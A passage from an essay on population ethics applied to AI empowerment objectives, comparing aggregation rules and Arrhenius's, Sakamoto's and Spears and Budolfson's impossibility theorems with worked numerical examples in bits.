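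### Humanity as the beneficiary

Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and only needs to empower us. The argument is clearest for one beneficiary. An AI that maximizes another agent's empowerment follows a form of the golden rule, because it does what it would want done if it were that agent and cared about its own long-term future. In the early experiments Cannell describes, by Franzmeyer and colleagues, an assistant also helps a single leader, for example by opening a door or protecting the leader in a game of tag. These experiments support the idea of empowering another agent but can't show how to combine the empowerment of several agents.

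Cannell also expects two AIs designed to "empower humanity broadly" to have fairly similar utility functions, which would make cooperation easier. That is plausible if they use the same rule and the same list of people. But if both maximize average empowerment, and one omits the dead while the other counts them at 0 bits, they disagree about whether the death in the table is a loss.

"Humanity" could also mean a single agent made up of everyone. Its empowerment would be the joint capacity of all people's actions. If humanity were two people who control separate things and have 3 bits each, it would have 6 bits. If one died and the other took over the dead person's controls, humanity would still have 6 bits.

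Cannell hopes people will eventually be able to split and merge their minds, and thinks any realistic measure of empowerment faces the challenge of tracking an agent's identity as the agent changes. Suppose the two people with 3 bits merge into one mind with 6. If the assistant stops counting the two people, the average and the minimum both rise from 3 to 6, and P rises from 2 to 6. If it counts them as dead, with 0 bits each, alongside the new mind, the average falls to 2, the minimum to 0 and P to about −1. The sum stays at 6 in both cases (own calculation).

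If a person wants to die, an assistant that maximizes only that person's empowerment would always try to stop them, however settled the wish. An assistant that maximizes total empowerment across billions of people would have very little reason to intervene if doing so reduced anyone else's empowerment, because one death hardly changes the total. Under the worst-off rule, if the dead are counted at 0 bits, the assistant would sacrifice almost anything to prevent the first death but would be indifferent to every later one.

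## Rules between total and average, and the impossibility results

The sum rule favours large numbers of weakly empowered agents, while the average rule favours removing such agents or preventing their creation. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules in between, which subtract an amount from each agent's score, give less weight to extra agents, or weight agents by rank.

### Subtracting a critical level

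The critical-level rule of Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson subtracts a fixed number c from every score before adding:

V = (e₁ − c) + (e₂ − c) + … + (eₙ − c).

With c = 5 bits, ten people with 20 bits each have a value of 150. Any population whose members all have fewer than 5 bits has a negative value, however large it is. The neutral level is 5 bits whoever else exists, so counting distant, powerless agents doesn't change whether adding someone is an improvement.

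With a critical level of 5 bits, adding one powerless agent changes the value by −5, while adding three agents with 3 bits each changes it by −6, so the rule ranks adding the powerless agent higher (own calculation). *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) gives the wellbeing version, an instance of the sadistic conclusion. With a critical level of 10, adding ten people at wellbeing 5 changes the value by −50, while adding one person at −10 changes it by only −20.

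*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* raises another objection, which doesn't involve negative scores. The rule gives two agents with 3 bits each a value of −4, and ten agents with 4 bits each a value of −10. It therefore ranks the two agents higher, although the ten have a higher total and average, and share their empowerment equally (own calculation).

Changing the critical level c replaces one problem with another. With c at 5 bits, more than 1,500 agents with 5.1 bits each outrank the ten people with 20, which seems wrong if 5 bits is very little control. If 5 bits is a lot, it seems just as wrong that one agent with exactly 5 bits outranks a million with 4.9 (own calculation). Sakamoto calls this second result a reversed repugnant conclusion. The rule also favours removing any agent below the critical level if nobody else loses empowerment.

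### Giving extra agents less weight

Hurka suggested in 1983 that the value of an extra person should depend on how many people already exist, and Yew-Kwang Ng gave the idea a precise form in 1989. Ng's rule multiplies the mean by a function f(n) that rises with population size but never exceeds a fixed limit.

Suppose f(n) = n/(n + 100). Ten people with 20 bits each have a value of 1.82. They outrank any number of agents with 1 bit each, whose value stays below 1, but any group of more than 1,000 agents with 2 bits each outranks them. A larger group is harder to outrank. A thousand people with 20 bits each have a value of 18.2, so they outrank any number of agents with 18 bits each, whose value stays below 18 (own calculation).

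Because the mean is S/n, this value simplifies to S/(n + 100), which is the average the population would have if it included a hundred more powerless agents. A newcomer raises the value if it has more than S/(n + 100) bits, so the neutral level equals the current value. That level is 1.82 bits for the ten people and 18.2 for the thousand. Removing an agent lowers the value if the agent is above the neutral level and raises it if the agent is below. Taking the 1-bit agent from the group with 10, 8, 3 and 1 bits lowers the value from 0.212 to 0.204. But in a group of ninety-nine agents with 12 bits and one with 1 bit, removing the weak one raises the value from 5.95 to 5.97 (own calculation). An assistant using this rule would therefore protect weak agents in small groups but have a reason to remove them from large ones.

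Ng's own function is

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹,

where k lies between 0 and 1, so f(n) approaches 1/(1 − k). *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* tests it with k = 0.9 and one person at a wellbeing level of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. Ng accepts that adding worthwhile lives can make a population worse, but argues that with k close to 1 this happens only in less troubling cases. The trouble is that a k close to 1 also makes the rule behave more like the total view, and it then produces conclusions similar to the repugnant one.

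### Weighting agents by rank

We can also list agents in order of empowerment, multiply their scores by 1, k, k² and so on, and add the results. The philosopher Theodore Sider examined a rule that starts with the best-off. Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted rule, whose optional critical level is set to zero here, starts with the worst-off. When everyone has the same empowerment, both rules give the same value as Ng's function. With k = 0.9, the weights add up to less than 10, so the value for any number of agents with 13 bits each stays below 130. Ten people with 20 bits each have a value of 130.3 and therefore rank higher (own calculation).

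Under Asheim and Zuber's rule, a weak newcomer goes first on the list and reduces the weight of everyone better off. A newcomer to the group of ten would need more than 13.03 bits to raise the value. Under Sider's rule, any newcomer with some control raises the value, because it reduces the weight only of agents who are no better off than the newcomer.

However, Sider's rule favours inequality. Two agents with 10 bits each have a value of 19, but agents with 15 and 4.5 bits have a value of 19.05, despite a lower total (own calculation). Sider rejected the rule for this reason.

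The next table compares the rules in three cases. In the first two, newcomers join ten people who have 20 bits each. In the third, one of the hundred agents has 1 bit and the rest have 12 each (own calculation).

| Rule | Neutral level in bits | Adding one powerless agent or three with 3 bits | Removing the 1-bit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level, c = 5 | 5 | The one | Better |
| Mean times n/(n + 100) | 1.82 | The three | Better |
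| Ng, k = 0.9 | 8.82 | The one | Better |
| Sider, k = 0.9 | 0 | The three | Worse |
| Asheim and Zuber, k = 0.9 | 13.03 | The one | Better |

Even under Sider's rule, removing the 1-bit agent lowers the value by only 0.00003, so almost any benefit to the others would justify it.

### A cycle of five populations

Each of these rules fixes one fault and introduces another. Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that this will keep happening. The 1999 theorem says that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions:

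- **Egalitarian Dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **Quality Addition:** There is some population with very high welfare whose addition is at least as good as adding any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Minimal Inequality Aversion:** However many best-off people lose, there is some larger number of worst-off people whose gains would make up for it, if everyone ends up equal.
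- **Non-Sadism:** Adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding any number with negative welfare.
- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority:** For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

Five populations show how the conditions conflict. This version uses bits, and a powerless agent replaces the person with slightly negative welfare.

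| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 15 agents with 20 bits, 1 with 0 |
| B | 10 agents with 20 bits, 6 with 3 |
| C | 1,000 agents with 3 bits |
| D | 1,000 agents with 2 bits |
| E | 15 agents with 20 bits, 985 with 1 |

1. A is at least as good as B, by Non-Extreme Priority. Both contain ten agents with 20 bits. A adds five more of them and a powerless agent, while B adds six agents with 3 bits.
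2. B is at least as good as C, by Quality Addition. Both contain six agents with 3 bits. B adds ten with 20 bits, and C adds 994 with 3.
3. C is better than D, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. D is at least as good as E, by Inequality Aversion. Moving from E to D takes 18 bits from each of fifteen agents and gives one bit to each of the other 985.
5. E is at least as good as A, by Non-Sadism. Both contain fifteen agents with 20 bits. E adds 985 with 1 bit, and A adds one with none.

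Steps 1 to 3 make A better than D, but steps 4 and 5 make D at least as good as A.

Someone could accept the conditions but reject a step for these particular numbers, because three of the conditions require only that some suitable number exists. The general proof therefore starts with whatever numbers satisfy steps 1 and 2, then uses enough weak agents to satisfy step 4.

Every rule in this comparison rejects at least one step (own calculation, with the settings used above and ξ = 1 for P).

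| Rule | Steps it rejects |
|---|---|
| Sum | 2 |
| Average | 5 |
| Minimum | 1 |
| Critical level | 5 |
| Mean times n/(n + 100) | 2 and 5 |
| Sider | 4 |
| Asheim and Zuber | 5 |
| Heitzig and Potham's P | 1 and 5 |

The theorem requires only that we can order levels of welfare, not that we can add or average them, so the contradiction would remain if we counted options instead of bits. Arrhenius also allows some populations to be incomparable.

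### Conditions on a scale without negative values

Egalitarian Dominance, Quality Addition and Inequality Aversion keep their meaning when applied to empowerment. Non-Sadism and Non-Extreme Priority refer to negative welfare, so taken literally they don't apply to empowerment, which is never below 0 bits, and the contradiction disappears. Replacing negative welfare with 0 bits restores the proof but changes what we have to accept.

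Step 5 loses the most force when welfare is replaced with bits of empowerment. The original choice between adding people with good lives and adding people with bad ones becomes a choice between adding 985 agents with one switch each and adding a single powerless agent. If the agents with switches are thermostats, a developer could reasonably prefer to add just one useless device, but the step is much harder to reject if they are people who value what little control they have.

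Step 1 keeps most of its plausibility. Under this step, large gains for enough agents can outweigh one agent's loss of its last few bits. Anyone who thinks people have a right to some minimum of control would reject this, whether or not zero is the lowest possible score.

A designer who puts the border between good and bad positions at 5 bits can apply the original conditions directly. The weak agents in the cycle could have 6, 7 and 8 bits instead of 1, 2 and 3, and the powerless agent could have 4.9. The critical-level rule then accepts step 5 and rejects step 2, because it is the total view with 5 bits as zero (own calculation). The rule therefore violates a condition wherever the designer puts the border, but the choice of border determines which one.

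Some of the theorems don't need negative values. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives short proofs of six of them, and the first two use only positive levels. The first combines Egalitarian Dominance with the Quantity condition, which says that a large enough increase in population can make up for a slight loss for everyone. The second uses the same reasoning as Huemer's argument from benign addition.

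Suppose we start with ten people at 20 bits and lower everyone's empowerment one bit at a time, each time enlarging the population enough to make the outcome at least as good as the one before. After eighteen steps everyone has 2 bits. Raising them all to 3 is an improvement, so some population with 3 bits each outranks the original ten. Losing one bit is a large loss because it halves a person's options, but 1,800 steps of 0.01 bits also lead to 2 bits, and each removes only about 0.7% of the options. Rules that limit the value of population size have to reject some step. With f(n) = n/(n + 100), for instance, a million people with 20 bits outrank any number with 19 (own calculation).

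*The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021) objects that Arrhenius's theorems all assume a finite chain of slight differences between any two levels of welfare. Without that assumption, a rule that gives some goods absolute priority can satisfy all the conditions. Levels of empowerment measured in bits always form such a chain, so a designer could avoid the theorems this way only by ranking particular abilities instead of counting bits. The paper also proves that the impossibility holds without the assumption when options have uncertain outcomes, as an assistant's options nearly always do.

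*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) addresses its argument to people who accept the repugnant conclusion. Its theorem concerns a worse conclusion, that many lives barely worth living, together with any number of terrible lives, are better than a population of excellent lives. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and showed that a slightly weaker result holds. The theorem has little bearing on empowerment, because bits don't measure how good a life is.

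### Giving an assistant an uncertain objective

Eckersley argues that impossibility theorems are a practical problem for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical care. Any objective that ranks every pair of outcomes will violate some strong moral intuition. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking.

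Combining the total and the average at a fixed exchange rate doesn't help either, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make the average irrelevant in a much larger one. Eckersley also thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the unwelcome conclusions while people disagree so much about which to accept.

The proposed alternative is an explicitly uncertain objective. In one version, the system leaves some comparisons undecided, and Eckersley proves that these must include at least two steps of a cycle. For example, if steps 1 to 4 above hold, A is better than E, which contradicts step 5 rather than leaving it undecided.

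In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each comparison. In a cycle of n steps, at least one step must have a probability of failing of 1/n or more, which is 20% for the five populations. Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 25% each to the sum, the average, the minimum and Sider's rule. Each rule rejects a different step, so steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 each hold with a probability of 75%, and step 3 is certain (own calculation).

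These probabilities aren't enough to determine what the assistant should do. If it compares two populations at a time and chooses the one that is probably at least as good, it can go from E to D, then to C, B and A, and back to E, creating and removing hundreds of agents. Eckersley suggests acting only when one option is more likely to be best by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. This would prevent the cycle, but it passes the decision to a person with the same conflicting intuitions. Eckersley also considers doing nothing, choosing at random and searching for a better option, and concedes that none of these is ideal.

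Another objection is that leaving a comparison undecided doesn't satisfy a condition that requires the comparison. The 1999 theorem already allows incomparable populations, and its conditions still require one population to be at least as good as another. Eckersley calls an undecided comparison "uncertain satisfaction", which is better than a clear violation but less than the condition requires. Allowing "better than" to form cycles wouldn't help either. Arrhenius reports that the theorems can be restated in terms of what one ought to choose, and that they then lead to situations where every available action is wrong.

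Uncertainty also protects people only where the candidate rules disagree. Four of the five compromise rules favour removing the 1-bit agent from the hundred, so an assistant uncertain only among those five would probably remove it. The agent's only effect is to lower the score, so this is a reason to doubt Eckersley's unproven conjecture that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others who pose no threat to a wide range of objectives.

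### Avoiding both conclusions at once

Sakamoto shows that a rule can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion while meeting four standard requirements. It treats people impartially, counts a gain for anyone as an improvement if nobody loses, never counts a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as a loss, and changes continuously with people's wellbeing. A simple version of the rule for empowerment is

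V = f(S) + G,

where f rises with the total S but has an upper limit, and G is the geometric mean, the nth root of all n scores multiplied together. The limit on f stops large numbers from compensating for low scores.

The weakness is that G falls to zero if anyone's score is zero. With f(S) = S/(S + 100), ten people with 20 bits each have a value of 20.67, and adding one powerless agent lowers it to 0.67 (own calculation). Sakamoto describes a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people that loses nearly all its value when one person with zero wellbeing joins. He calls such results unacceptable.

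The problem is worse for empowerment, because an assistant that scores people moment by moment will often find someone powerless. While anyone is in a coma, G is zero and the rule ranks outcomes by S alone, as the sum rule does. The assistant would then gain a great deal by removing the person in the coma.

A natural repair is to require that adding someone at zero should not be a loss if everyone else gains enough. Sakamoto proves that this small addition makes the requirements inconsistent. Applied to ten people with 20 bits, the argument runs as follows (own calculation):

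1. Suppose that raising the ten people to 40 bits each is enough to make up for adding one powerless agent.
2. By continuity and avoidance of the sadistic conclusion, once a population includes someone at zero, adding more people at zero makes no difference. We can therefore add another 399,989.
3. Sharing the 400 bits equally among all 400,000 agents gives them 0.001 bits each, which is at least as good.
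4. Raising everyone to 0.002 bits is better still, so 400,000 almost powerless agents outrank the original ten people.

Step 2 depends on comparing scores slightly above zero with scores slightly below it. Empowerment is never negative, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. The mean times n/(n + 100) meets all the conditions when we apply them literally to bits, because the ban on the sadistic conclusion no longer rules anything out. But it still gives a higher score to adding one powerless agent to the ten people than to adding three agents with 1 bit each (own calculation).

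Sakamoto's last impossibility result doesn't need negative values, so it also applies to bits. It uses stronger versions of both bans. The ban on sadism now says that if one group is better than another, adding the better group to an existing population must be at least as good as adding the worse one. The other ban rules out any fixed level at which a large enough population would outrank every population of people with positive scores. No continuous rule can satisfy both bans if it also counts every gain that harms no one as an improvement, never ranks an equal distribution below an unequal one with the same total, and has a neutral level for at least one population.

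The proof relies on separability, which means that unaffected agents never matter to a comparison. This follows from the stronger ban on sadism together with continuity and the requirement about gains. If adding an agent at level c leaves the value of one population unchanged, it then does so for every population. We can therefore add agents at c to any population without changing its value, and then share everything equally. With enough added agents, the average comes as close to c as we like, so a large population slightly above c outranks the original one. Under the critical-level rule, for example, enough agents with 5.1 bits outrank any other population.

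Dropping one of the other requirements avoids the impossibility, but has drawbacks. Sakamoto shows that if continuity is dropped, leximin satisfies the remaining requirements when copies of the best-off member fill the smaller population's missing places. This is also one of Zuber's rules. If the requirement of a neutral level is dropped, a rule could always rank the smaller population higher, which Sakamoto considers plainly unacceptable. Heitzig and Potham's P avoids the impossibility in the same way, because its neutral level is infinite.

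### Repugnant conclusions with an unaffected group

Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant Conclusions* that every plausible way of ranking populations implies some version of the repugnant conclusion. The usual definition assumes that nobody else exists, but theirs also allows for an unaffected group that exists in both outcomes. A rule then implies a repugnant conclusion if, for some such group, adding enough people with very low wellbeing is better than adding people with excellent lives.

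When a million powerless agents already exist, the average rule can rank adding many slightly empowered agents above adding a few highly empowered ones, as the section on summing showed. With the same starting population, the mean times n/(n + 100) also ranks adding 201 agents with one switch (1 bit) each above adding ten people with 20 bits each. The critical-level rule with c = 5 does not, because unaffected agents cancel out and each 1-bit newcomer lowers the value by 4 (own calculation).

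Sakamoto replies that the impossibility result depends on what Spears and Budolfson call sign axioms, which many acceptable rules don't satisfy. Sakamoto also doubts that the wider conclusion is always repugnant. If a million people have no control over anything, giving 201 newcomers one choice each may not seem obviously worse than giving ten newcomers a million options each. But if Spears and Budolfson are right, a developer can't choose between rules just by asking which avoids every repugnant conclusion. The developer has to compare how often each rule would lead to one in the situations the assistant will face.
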